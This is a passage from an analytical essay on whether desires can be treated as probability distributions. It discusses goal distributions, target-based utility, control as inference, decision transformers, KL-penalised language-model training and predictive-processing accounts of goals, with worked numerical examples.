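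This fixes the unit but leaves the temperature undetermined. If someone chooses at random in this way, we could estimate the temperature from her choices. For example, if she takes coffee over tea 73% of the time, the utility gap between them is one temperature unit. But an agent who always takes the best option would behave the same at any temperature, so we couldn't infer the temperature from her choices, and it is part of the goal distribution but not of her preferences.

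The temperature is more than a choice of units when the agent has to weigh its preferences against something else, because it can then affect behavior. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, built an agent that values both preferred observations and information about its environment. A higher temperature makes information count for more relative to reward. One setting worked for all four of their control problems, and on the three where they varied it, the agent still succeeded with its preferences scaled down to a tenth. So the temperature may not need careful tuning in practice.

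A different problem appears if the café lists Assam and Darjeeling separately and the customer likes them equally. There are now four outcomes, with exponentials 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1. Tea's total share rises from 0.245 to 0.39 and coffee's falls to 0.53. With a third equally good tea, tea's total share would exceed coffee's, although she would still choose coffee over any of the teas.

The repair is to give each outcome a starting weight m(x), its base measure:

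p*(x) ∝ m(x) exp(u(x)/τ)

If coffee, tea and nothing each have a weight of 1/3, and the two teas split tea's 1/3 between them, tea's total share returns to 0.245. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, uses a formula of this form and takes the weights from a reference version of the model. A person's wants have no obvious counterpart to that reference version. Equal weights for coffee, tea and nothing look natural only because the menu happened to list those three options. We could take the weights from what the customer expects to drink by default, but then her goals would change whenever her expectations did.

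The base measure also helps only an agent who maximizes, and a matching agent still has the problem. The maximizer should now maximize the expected logarithm of p*(x)/m(x), which is again her expected utility divided by τ, minus a constant. For the matching agent, getting Assam for certain diverges from her goal distribution by 2.10, and a coin flip between Assam and Darjeeling by only 1.41, so she would rather flip the coin than order either tea, although she likes them equally. For the same reason, no choice of weights would have made the seventh spring in the guidebook as attractive as clean water had been before.

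### Zero, infinity and 70% coffee

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an outcome with a goal probability of zero is infinitely bad. If the customer's goal distribution assigns zero to being scalded, every drink with any chance of scalding her scores infinitely badly, and she has no reason to prefer the safer of two risky cups. But the formula never assigns a probability of zero to an outcome with a finite utility. If being scalded is 20 units worse than having nothing, it gets a probability of about two in ten billion, which is enough to give the two cups different scores. Lee and colleagues assume that every probability is positive.

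Utilities with no upper limit cause more trouble. If someone gets one unit of utility from every paperclip, however many there already are, the exponentials of their utilities add up to infinity, so we can't divide by the sum. Infinitely many equally good outcomes would have the same effect. When a reader raised the problem, johnswentworth replied that we can skip the division and work with ratios, which still show how much better one outcome is than another. But the weights then don't add up to 1, so the goal no longer has the format of a credence.

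A goal distribution with 70% on coffee could mean that the customer wants coffee fairly strongly, or that she wants it on seven mornings out of ten. A maximizing agent with this distribution drinks coffee every morning, because coffee is the most probable outcome. A matching agent tries to give itself a 70% chance of coffee each morning. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) describes the same contrast between maximizing the expected log probability, which keeps the agent's possible futures as narrow as possible, and minimizing divergence, which keeps them as broad as possible while the agent still attains its goals.

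The best reply is to decide which meaning we intend and build it into the outcomes. If the customer enjoys variety, the outcomes she cares about are whole weeks of drinks, and her utility is highest for weeks with the right balance. She can then choose the week with the highest utility, without flipping a coin to decide what to drink on Monday. The percentages in her goal distribution would always measure how strongly she desires each outcome, and how often she wants each drink would be part of the outcomes themselves.

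### Gottwald and Braun on desired distributions

In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) ask whether preferences should be expressed as a desired distribution at all. They compare several methods of choosing an act with such a distribution and find that the methods use it in different ways.

The most literal method is to draw a goal from the desired distribution and then infer which act would have led to it. Suppose the café's coffee machine works one morning in a hundred. The customer can queue for coffee, and will probably get nothing, or go to another counter where tea is certain. If she has no prior leaning towards either, she queues whenever she draws coffee or nothing as her goal, which is about three mornings in four, even though queuing has an expected utility of 0.02 and tea has a utility of 1. As Gottwald and Braun say, this method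 accounts for how desirable a goal is but not for how achievable it is.

Other methods, such as expected utility, weigh each outcome's desirability by its probability given the act. Treating reward as evidence of success and conditioning on success does the same. Early versions of active inference instead try to make the distribution of outcomes match the desired one, and later versions add a penalty for acts whose observations are hard to predict. Gottwald and Braun conclude that what matters is "how predictions and goals are interwoven into action", rather than the choice between utilities and probabilities.

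They also think that the two notations nearly coincide if utilities are just log probabilities, but that utility then becomes a much weaker concept. Economists restrict utility functions so that choices can reveal them and some patterns of choice would count as evidence against them. A probability distribution can fit any behavior, including that of a customer who orders at random. This partly supports Gillen's complaint that the new theories can explain anything. Utility theory avoids the same complaint only by keeping its restrictions.

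### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

An older proposal turns utilities into probabilities without an exponential. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, rescale utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and interpret the utility of x as the probability that x is at least as good as some uncertain target. The customer's utilities become 1, 0.5 and 0. We can imagine she is unsure what will satisfy her this morning, with a 50% chance that only coffee will do and a 50% chance that tea would be good enough. The expected utility of an order is then the probability that it meets her target.

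A guaranteed coffee meets the target with probability 1, the random mix that matched p* with probability 0.79, and the coin flip with probability 0.75. Expected utility ranks them in the same order, and neither ranking rewards randomness for its own sake. The proposal also avoids most of the objections to p*. Multiplying utilities by ten has no effect, because they are rescaled to the same range. Two equally good teas each have a 50% chance of being good enough, so listing them separately changes nothing. The worst outcome has a probability of zero, but it need not be infinitely bad. However, the proposal requires limits on how good and how bad outcomes can be, while the exponential formula works even when utilities have no lower limit.

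Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, argue that utilities are probabilities. The woman's utility of 0.75 for staying thirsty, for instance, was the chance of winning in a gamble. Other decision theorists had called such numbers "preference probabilities", but kept them apart from real probabilities because they didn't belong to any observable event. For Bordley and LiCalzi, the event is that staying thirsty meets her target. They also prove that Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility, can't distinguish an agent who maximizes expected utility from one who maximizes the probability of meeting a target.

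It is less clear what the target could be. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest it might be what the agent would get by opting out of the decision, a threshold for avoiding ruin that she knows only roughly, or what someone in her position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these fully convinces them. The idea does neatly explain risk aversion, though. On this view, people who avoid risk think their target is probably low, so a modest sure gain will most likely be enough to meet it.

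Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) confirm in *Benchmarking real-valued acts* that the equivalence with expected utility requires the target to be independent of what the act delivers. Often the two are dependent. For example, an investor needs a higher return when inflation is high, and inflation may also affect the returns on her shares. People also raise their targets when they hear of a promising prospect. Bordley and LiCalzi regard this dependence as an advantage, since an agent can use one target for high inflation and another for low, and combine them by the ordinary rules of probability.

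However, the distribution of the target is not a goal distribution. If the customer's utilities were 1.9 for tea and 2 for coffee, there would be a 95% chance that tea was good enough and a 5% chance that she needed coffee. The target distribution would put 0.95 on tea, and an agent who tried to match it would mostly drink tea, even though the customer prefers coffee.

Still, this proposal brings goals closer to beliefs than the exponential does, because the customer's utility for tea is now her credence that tea would be good enough. If she learns that only coffee will do, conditioning on this lowers that credence, and her utility for tea falls with it. But her credences don't explain why she tries to meet the target, since another customer could have all the same credences and want to miss it.

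## Choosing actions by conditioning on success

The target proposal turned a utility into the probability of an event, but the agent still needed a separate rule to make that event as probable as possible. Control as inference, a method from robotics and reinforcement learning, is meant to work without that rule. The agent assumes that it will succeed, infers which actions it would probably have taken if it did, and takes them. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) dates a major shift towards this approach to 2006, when Emanuel Todorov showed that inference could solve a class of control problems. Levine (2018) gives the standard statement of the approach in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

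### A variable for success

The agent starts with an ordinary model of the world, which gives the probability of each state after each act. For every moment, Levine adds a variable O, the "optimality variable", which equals 1 if the moment went well and 0 otherwise, and sets

P(O = 1 given state and act) = exp(reward)

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. The agent can always arrange this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them, since the zero point is arbitrary. It then conditions on O = 1 at every moment, just as the woman in the cottage conditioned on the notice. Each possible course of events ends up with a probability proportional to

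P(course of events) × exp(total reward)

and the agent reads off how probable each act has become.

Suppose the café customer always gets what she orders, and starts with equal probabilities for ordering coffee, tea and nothing. Subtracting 2 from her utilities gives 0, −1 and −2, so her chances of success are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing these by their total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which matches her goal distribution at a temperature of 1. Here, though, the numbers are credences about what she will order, given that the morning goes well.

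This version partly avoids the problem with two kinds of tea. If she orders tea without saying which kind and the café chooses between Assam and Darjeeling, listing them as separate outcomes changes nothing, because her model of the café already divides the probability between them. But if she has to name one, and starts with equal probabilities for all four orders, the total probability of tea rises to 0.39, as before.

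For longer plans, the agent works backwards from the last step, computing for each state the chance that everything from there on will go well. Standard inference algorithms can do this. For example, *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Adamiat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car whose engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley. To reach its goal, the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The paper adds the desired future observations to a model of the car's motion, and ordinary inference produces a plan that gets the car to its goal.

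The goal enters as evidence, so the model of the world can stay unbiased. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, emphasize this and contrast it with active inference, which builds the goal into the model itself. Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, regard the optimality variable as merely a way to write any cost as the logarithm of a probability. To make a robot arm reach a certain point, they can drop this variable and condition on a made-up sensor reading that puts the arm there. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve, the log probability of this reading falls with the square of the arm's distance from the point, and squared distance is a common cost function in robotics. Assuming a more accurate sensor makes the goal stricter.

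### The lucky gambler

Control as inference runs into trouble when acts have uncertain results. Suppose an agent can take a safe act that pays 1, or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.6. The agent gives each act a prior probability of 0.5, subtracts 3 from every reward and conditions on success:

| | Before | Chance of success | Product | After |
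|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.36 |
| Gamble and win | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.53 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.11 |

Conditioning on success gives the gamble a probability of 64%. Success is good evidence that the agent gambled and won, because nothing else makes success certain. Conditioning also raises the agent's credence that it will win if it gambles from 0.20 to 0.83, although the actual odds have not changed.

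Levine explains that plain conditioning treats the agent as if it could control the world as well as its own acts, but with a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the new odds from the true ones. If the agent could raise the gamble's chance of winning to 0.83, the expected reward would be 2.50. Subtracting the penalty of 0.93 leaves 1.57, which is more than the safe act's 1. In the café, lowering the temperature made a matching agent behave more like a maximizing one, but here it makes matters worse. The agent chooses the gamble 92% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

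Part of the problem comes from the exponential. In a single choice, conditioning on success favors acts in proportion to their chance of success, and exp(reward) rises more and more steeply as rewards grow. If the chance of success were a third of the reward, it would be 0.33 for the safe act and 0.20 for the gamble, and the agent would choose the safe act with probability 62.5%. The target proposal would rank the two acts the same way. But the agent would still be wrong about its luck. If it assumed it would gamble, it would now be certain of winning, because a losing gamble would never count as a success.

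Conditioning on success can also distort beliefs about the present. After the woman in the cottage read the notice, her credence that the water was clean was 0.20. Suppose she starts out equally likely to drink or stay thirsty, and treats the utility of each outcome as its chance of success. Success is more likely if the water is clean, so conditioning on it raises her credence in clean water to 0.37, even though she has learned nothing new about the pipes.

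### Keeping the world fixed

Levine fixes this by holding constant the probabilities of the starting state and of what follows each act, so that only the probabilities of the acts can change. Each act's weight then depends on its expected reward. The safe act has a weight of exp(1), about 2.72, and the gamble exp(0.6), about 1.82, so the safe act has a 60% probability. Lowering the temperature now makes the safe act more likely, and at 0.5 its probability is 69%.

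Levine admits that this is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying", because it departs from plain inference in the model. He then presents it as variational inference, a standard technique that replaces a distribution with the closest one, measured by KL divergence, from some restricted family. People normally restrict the family because the exact answer is too hard to compute, and a wider family would give a better approximation. For the gambler, the exact answer took only a small table to compute, and the purpose of the restriction is to rule that answer out. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that without this restriction, even an approximate answer tilts the agent's predictions towards states of high value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature", but if choosing really were inference,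 exact inference should be the ideal.

Another way to repair the method is to treat whole policies as the hypotheses. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) shows that in a single choice with random rewards, this matches Levine's repaired version but not plain conditioning. A policy's weight depends on its average result, so a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. The two repairs differ when the agent can return to the same place. An agent that has drawn a policy does the same thing on every visit, while an agent following Levine's version draws a new action each time.

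As the gambler example shows, treating a goal as evidence without restricting inference from it changes every credence that bears on success, including credences about luck and about pipes. The change is harmless for credences about the agent's own acts, because the agent then performs the act it expects, but nothing similar makes the other new credences true. The algorithm therefore needs information about which variables the agent controls, and a list of probabilities doesn't contain it. The control mask used by Samiei and colleagues supplied this kind of information in their dependency graphs.

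### Predicting what a winner would do

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds agents from a predictive model that uses the same type of neural network as language models. The training data are records of past play that list the state, the action and the total reward still to come at every step. The model learns to predict each action from the rest of the record. To use the model, a person specifies a high total reward, and the model predicts what a player who went on to earn that much would do next. The agent takes that action, and the program subtracts any reward it earns from the specified total before the next prediction.

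In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on random walks through a network of points. When they asked for the highest possible return, it produced the shortest paths. Trained instead on half a million recorded Atari moves, it did about as well as a leading conventional method on three of four games. On the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and the conventional method scored 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

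A comment under *On Goal-Models* recommends decision transformers as a toy model of inference from goals. The commenter notes that these models have no utility function and that their beliefs never change, yet they do a decent job with little compute. But they don't reliably pick the action most likely to produce the requested result, for three known reasons.

One of them is luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Both actions appear equally often in the training data. A third of the players who got 1 had gambled, so a model asked for a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data can't fix this, because the model already predicts correctly how often players who got 1 had gambled.

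Paster and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, such an agent reliably achieves a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of future states unchanged, given the acts so far. Conditioning on a goal is therefore safe when the goal gives no information about the world, a condition that Levine's repair imposes. Their own repair, ESPER, groups the records in a way that reveals nothing about luck and relabels each record with its group's average return. The gamble in the earlier example would get the label 0.6, and asking for 1 would then produce the safe act. On their gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0, the maximum, against −0.02 for a decision transformer. It also did better on the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57).

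The second reason is confounding, where a hidden fact influences both the acts in the records and their results. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, but can't see what the expert knew, opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert never opened a box without one, though the true chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the agent's own acts as interventions, which are evidence about their effects but not about their causes. They add that choosing a goal is also an act, so an agent that conditions on its goal as if it had observed it can end up with false beliefs about hidden facts, as the woman in the cottage did about the pipes.

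Finally, these agents choose early actions using predictions of how later ones will be played. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a card game in which a player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever cards follow. A player who opens with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. A model trained on these players and conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would have followed a diamond with two more and won for certain. It chooses the first card as if the next two would be played at random, although it will condition on winning when it chooses those too.

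Here the goal has too little effect on the agent's beliefs, whereas the gambler's goal had too much. Douglas and colleagues address this by retraining the model on games it has played and won. Each round of retraining raises the chance that it opens with a diamond, from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5 and so on. They prove that for games with a win-or-lose reward, repeating this leads to an optimal policy. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83. Retraining can also reduce confounding. In a padlock puzzle where only the experts knew part of the code, it cut a measure of the model's false confidence about eightfold, although the rate at which the model found the solution barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

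*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes updates of this kind, which condition on observed successes, from control as inference, which in practice fixes the dynamics and solves a new control problem. The model's wins actually happened, so they are good evidence about how it plays, but Levine's agent conditions on a success that hasn't happened yet.

### Training a language model as updating it

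A language model gives a probability to every possible text. Developers often train it further with a reward that reflects which texts people prefer. If they maximized the reward alone, the best possible result would be a model that always writes the single highest-scoring text. They therefore subtract a penalty, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence of the new model from the original one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result is then

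P_new(text) ∝ P_old(text) × exp(reward / β)

This is the formula for conditioning on success, with the original model as the prior and β as the temperature. Suppose the original model gives three replies the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the new probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Without the penalty, the model would always give the third reply.

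If the only requirement is that the model never curses, the update is ordinary conditioning on the absence of curses. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the new model is the old one conditioned on the text being inoffensive. In both cases the model generates the whole text, so no outside chance events affect the result. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for agents that act over many steps, but the proof assumes that training can produce any distribution over courses of events. This assumption fails if the agent's surroundings respond at random, because training the agent doesn't change the probabilities of those responses.

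Korbak and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference, rather than reward maximization, explains why this kind of training works. Maximizing reward without the penalty ruins the model, while some methods that minimize divergence without maximizing a reward do about as well as the usual method. But they also show that the same training is reward maximization if the penalty is counted as part of the reward. The practical advantage of the Bayesian description is that it separates the question of which distribution we want from the question of how closely training approximates it.

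Recent work has found serious problems with the approximation. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that only distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. The ideal result would be the original model restricted to valid answers, but a language model generally can't represent that distribution. With a small penalty, training drifts towards models that repeat a few valid answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) connects this kind of collapse with the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. If the ideal model would split its answers evenly between two good solutions, a model that always gives the first solution has a divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69. In the opposite order the divergence would be infinite, but minimizing it would require samples from the ideal model, which are too hard to get.

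*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the variety of a model's answers keeps declining without the penalty. The penalty preserves variety when the original model is already capable, with some loss of accuracy on the training problems, but it can hinder learning when the original model is weak. One would expect a good or bad prior to have these effects. However, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on settings such as the size of the penalty. Their result describes the ideal endpoint of training exactly, but it is much less informative about where training actually ends up.

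### Whether the goal has become a belief

In these methods, one algorithm processes both goals and beliefs, but that does not make the goals beliefs. In Imohiosen and colleagues' robot, real sensor readings and made-up ones that represent goals enter the same sum and go through the same calculations. The goals and beliefs share a format and also concern the same variables. A time setting distinguishes them by treating readings up to the present as measurements and later ones as goals. If someone entered the made-up reading at the present moment, the robot would conclude that its arm was already at the target.

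The optimality variable doesn't respond to evidence as a belief should, either. If the gambler loses, he has direct evidence that this step went badly, and he should stop believing that it went well. Levine's method still sets O = 1 for that step. Because exp(reward) is never exactly zero, this causes no contradiction, and he can go on assuming success after any number of losses.

The same model of the world can also serve opposite goals. If the café customer conditions on O = 0, she never orders coffee, and orders nothing 58% of the time. The probabilities in her model are the same as before, including the chance that each drink would count as a success. A Humean would say that her desire lies in which value of O she conditions on.

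The language model is a harder case because its goal does end up in its probabilities. Before the reward training, those probabilities were predictions of what people write. Afterwards, they are a policy for choosing what to write. They may give less weight to insults, but nobody has discovered that people are more polite than the original model predicted, so the original model is still the better guide to what people write.

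The best argument on the other side is that success is sometimes an ordinary event that has a probability. For example, readers either will or won't find a text offensive, and a reward equal to the log probability that they won't expresses a belief. But that belief is only about which texts are inoffensive, and someone who wants to offend readers could hold it too.

In one case, a goal does produce a belief in the full sense. When the agent conditions on success while holding the world fixed, it gets new credences about what it will do. If it acts on them, they are accurate because of what it wants.

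## Goals as predictions that the agent acts to make true

In control as inference, the agent assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions it would then have taken. Some theorists of the brain think a goal is nothing more than an assumption of this kind, which is the boldest version of the claim that beliefs and desires are the same attitude. On their view, the thirsty woman predicts that she will drink, and she holds this prediction too firmly to revise it when her mouth stays dry, so she goes to the tap. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, quoted by Yon and colleagues, describe desired outcomes as "those that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain".

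### Predictive processing and precision

The claim comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain is a layered model of the world. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. In the standard version, the lower layer sends back only the prediction error, the difference between its actual activity and the predicted activity. A prediction can be a pattern of activity in the visual system, and it need not be conscious or take the form of a sentence.

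The brain can remove a prediction error by revising the prediction or by acting on the world to make the prediction true. On this account, to pick up a mug, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm already at the mug. This is false at first, but the mismatch triggers reflexes that move the arm until the prediction is true.

Which way the brain goes is supposed to depend on precision, the weight that a prediction or an observation gets in updating. Suppose an agent predicts that its body temperature is 37°C, and its senses give a reading of 35. The best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their precisions:

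Estimate = (precision of prediction × 37 + precision of reading × 35) / sum of the precisions

| Precision of prediction | Precision of reading | Estimate | Gap from prediction | Gap from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 36.98 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 100 | 35.02 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Precision is the inverse of variance, so a precision of 100 means a typical error of 0.1 degrees, and a precision of 1 means one of 1 degree. In the first row, the estimate hardly moves and stays almost two degrees above the reading. If the agent won't revise its prediction, it has to act, perhaps by shivering or moving closer to a fire. In the second row, the agent concludes that it is cold and can drop the prediction.

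Precision alone doesn't explain why the agent acts in one case and changes its mind in the other. If we square each gap, multiply it by its precision and add the results, both rows come to 3.96, and warming up would reduce this total by the same amount in both. The precisions determine what the agent believes, but something else must hold the prediction fixed in the first case and let it change in the second. High precision can't hold it fixed indefinitely, because in ordinary Bayesian updating each estimate becomes the next prediction. After a hundred independent readings of 35, the estimate in the first row would have fallen to 36.

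Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that the agent's model itself includes expectations about when to act and when to revise its predictions. They also explain where goals get their precision. Some predictions about the body, such as that blood sugar will stay adequate, are precise from birth. Others become precise through repetition, as habits do, or through learning from parents and peers. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, also start from the idea that the brain gives priority to certain predictions.

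### The dark room

An agent whose only aim is to reduce prediction error should find the most predictable place it can, such as a dark, silent room, and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this "dark room problem" through a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. *The Problems with Prediction* treats it as several related worries. People don't live like this, and Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* asks whether predictive processing can explain why.

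Hunger may not explain why someone would leave a dark room, because she can predict her own hunger very well while lying there. Sun and Firestone quote Colin Klein's version of the prediction: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If that prediction is accurate, she has no error to reduce by leaving.

Curiosity is a better answer to the dark-room problem. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, point out that an agent that reduces error over the long term has a reason to explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This explains why the agent would leave the room, but it doesn't explain much of what people do. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, mention people who replay a favorite song or reread a poem they know well, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, with little time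 left to benefit from better predictions.

The usual reply to the dark room problem is that agents have optimistic priors, which are predictions, resistant to revision, that they will be in good states, such as being well fed and hydrated. An agent that doesn't expect to sit in dark rooms is surprised to find itself in one. After a few hours without food, its prediction of a full stomach is badly wrong, and it leaves to make the prediction true. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that the optimism has to be realistic. They cite placebo treatments, which relieve pain because patients confidently expect relief. The effect extends to the spinal cord. It varies with how confident experimenters make the patients, but people who expect too much are soon disappointed.

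Sun and Firestone accept that optimistic priors would get the agent out of the room, but they object that the theory would have to keep adding them. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that supplies everything the body needs. Most people would still leave, so the theory would need more optimistic predictions, about friends and hikes for instance. Eventually we would be saying that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such explanations are either false or trivially true, since they would fit any behavior.

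Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that saying people give to charity because they want to is no more informative than saying they give because they predict they will. They add that their theory predicts what an organism will do once we specify its body, its surroundings and its initial expectations. This reply is fair up to a point, but neither explanation works if we infer the desire or the prediction from the behavior it is supposed to explain. Predictive processing therefore needs a way to measure precision independently of that behavior. The placebo experiments suggest one, because the experimenters changed people's confidence directly.

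Sun and Firestone also argue that appealing to optimism brings desires back in, because a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what the agent wants. An optimistic ascetic, for example, would predict a day alone rather than a feast. But a defender can drop the word "optimistic" and list each person's rigid predictions, including the ascetic's. Van de Cruys and colleagues treat a hunger striker this way, as someone whose political expectations temporarily have more precision than the signals from her stomach.

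Pessimistic predictions are a more serious problem. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If a prediction makes an agent act to fulfill it, she should set out to drink too much, and her friends, who now share the prediction, should buy her drinks. Likewise, an investor who expects a crash doesn't try to cause one. Sun and Firestone consider two replies. One is that the drinker doesn't know what she really predicts, but this makes people implausibly ignorant of their own minds. The other is that she predicts she will either drink too much or prevent it, but a similar reply doesn't work for the investor, who can't prevent the crash.

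A defender could also say that her prediction isn't precise enough to act as a goal. But she may be nearly certain of it, and Van de Cruys and colleagues tie a goal's precision to the agent's confidence that it can bring the predicted state about. She can easily get drunk, so her prediction would count as precise on their account too. Her confidence in an outcome is therefore a different quantity from her motivation to produce it, and precision can't measure both. The theory has no good answer to this objection, although it can answer the dark room problem.

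### Where the hand is and where it should be

Yon and colleagues worry that one state can't do both of these jobs because precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. In the first row of the table, the agent needs to warm up, but its best estimate of its own temperature is 36.98, so it believes it is not cold.

Defenders accept a similar consequence for movement. On their account, the brain gives incoming sensations less weight during an action until the prediction has come true. Yon and colleagues reply that people can act and monitor their actions at the same time. When something unexpectedly disturbs a visually guided reach, people correct it on the way. This would be hard if they had stopped registering where their hand was.

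A defender of the theory could propose that the brain gives less weight to signals from the muscles but not to vision. Vision would then track the hand while the prediction about the muscles pulled it towards the mug. This might well work, but one state would represent where the hand is and another where it is going, and the theory was supposed to merge the two. Yon and colleagues allow that some layers of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but their objection succeeds against the claim that no layer distinguishes them.

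### Klein's dilemma and Clark's reply

In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, Klein (2021) bases his objection about a thirsty woman on Lewis's formula about values and credences. She has to keep predicting that she drinks when thirsty through a long afternoon without a drink, yet drop that prediction when she reads a warning notice.

She could escape the dilemma if the prediction had exceptions built in, such as "unless the water is contaminated". But people also go without water during a religious fast or a hunger strike. Sun and Firestone ask how these exceptions could get into a prediction that can't be revised, since nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals. They add that a prediction with enough exceptions only describes what someone does and no longer explains it. Junker and colleagues think that even simple creatures would need an almost endless list of exceptions. The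 Humean explanation is much shorter. The woman learns a fact about the water and now prefers a drink from the shop.

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that goals differ in how far they resist evidence. A child who sees herself as a math whiz and then finds that she isn't very good at math will lower her expectations, and something that worked as a goal becomes more like a belief. This shows that goals can weaken, but it doesn't explain why they weaken at the right time. The child's goal weakens because she finds that she can't reach it. Contaminated water is as easy to drink as clean water, so the notice in the kitchen gives the woman no such reason to revise her prediction.

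Clark gives a better reply in his later work. He had earlier described the desire to drink a glass of water now as the prediction that one is drinking it now. *Extending the predictive mind* instead describes desires as counterfactual predictions, which concern what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. These predictions vary in form and in the stretch of time they cover, and the precision of each one relative to the others determines how strongly it motivates. According to Junker and colleagues, such a prediction resembles a belief because it forecasts the result of an action, and a desire because it is poised to cause that result.

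This deals with much of the dilemma. Before the woman reads the notice, she predicts that drinking from the tap will refresh her. Afterwards, she predicts that it will probably make her ill. Her longer-term prediction that she will be healthy and hydrated hasn't changed, but walking to the shop now fits it better than drinking from the tap. She doesn't need a list of exceptions, because she can use her model of the world to predict what each act would lead to.

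It is unclear which counterfactual prediction she should make true. She is 80% sure that the tap water would make her ill. Suppose the shop may be closed, so she is only 60% sure that walking there would get her a drink. If confidence motivates her, she will be more motivated to drink the tap water than to walk to the shop. To avoid this, she has to compare each forecast with her longer-term prediction and choose the act with the smallest expected mismatch. Clark's account can support this comparison, since he also describes counterfactual prediction errors, the errors that would result in various scenarios.

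But the comparison only helps if the longer-term prediction stays the same when the forecasts are bad, as her goal distribution had to when she learned that she would go to bed thirsty. The forecasts then work as beliefs because they change with the evidence, and the longer-term prediction works as a desire because it does not. Clark can call them all predictions without giving a Humean any reason to object. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing must give up either having only one kind of state or explaining everything that agents do. They think the newer version, which gives preferred outcomes their own distribution, has already given up having only one kind of state.

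Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, also objects that correcting guesses through error signals may be too slow. Klein imagines opening the front door and seeing an elephant. If the error signal shows only that the brain's guess was wrong, the brain may need many more guesses, and with a lion approaching, there may be no time for them. If the signal gives the full difference between the guess and the elephant, it carries as much information as a direct description of the elephant would, so the brain saves nothing by sending errors. This counts against running the whole brain on error signals, but not against the idea that a goal is a prediction. Klein accepts that predictive models work well for some tasks, including parts of vision and the control of movement.

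### Rigid predictions that nobody wants

Yon and colleagues also cite two disorders as evidence that wanting something is different from expecting it to be good or useful. People with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

But in predictive processing, "I will enjoy this" and "I will take this" are different predictions, and the second can be rigid when the first is gone. Yon and colleagues themselves describe the two sides of addiction as expectations about how pleasant the drug will be and expectations about one's own future actions, each with its own mechanism. Addiction shows that wanting and liking are separate, which a Humean also has to explain, but it doesn't show that wanting isn't a kind of prediction.

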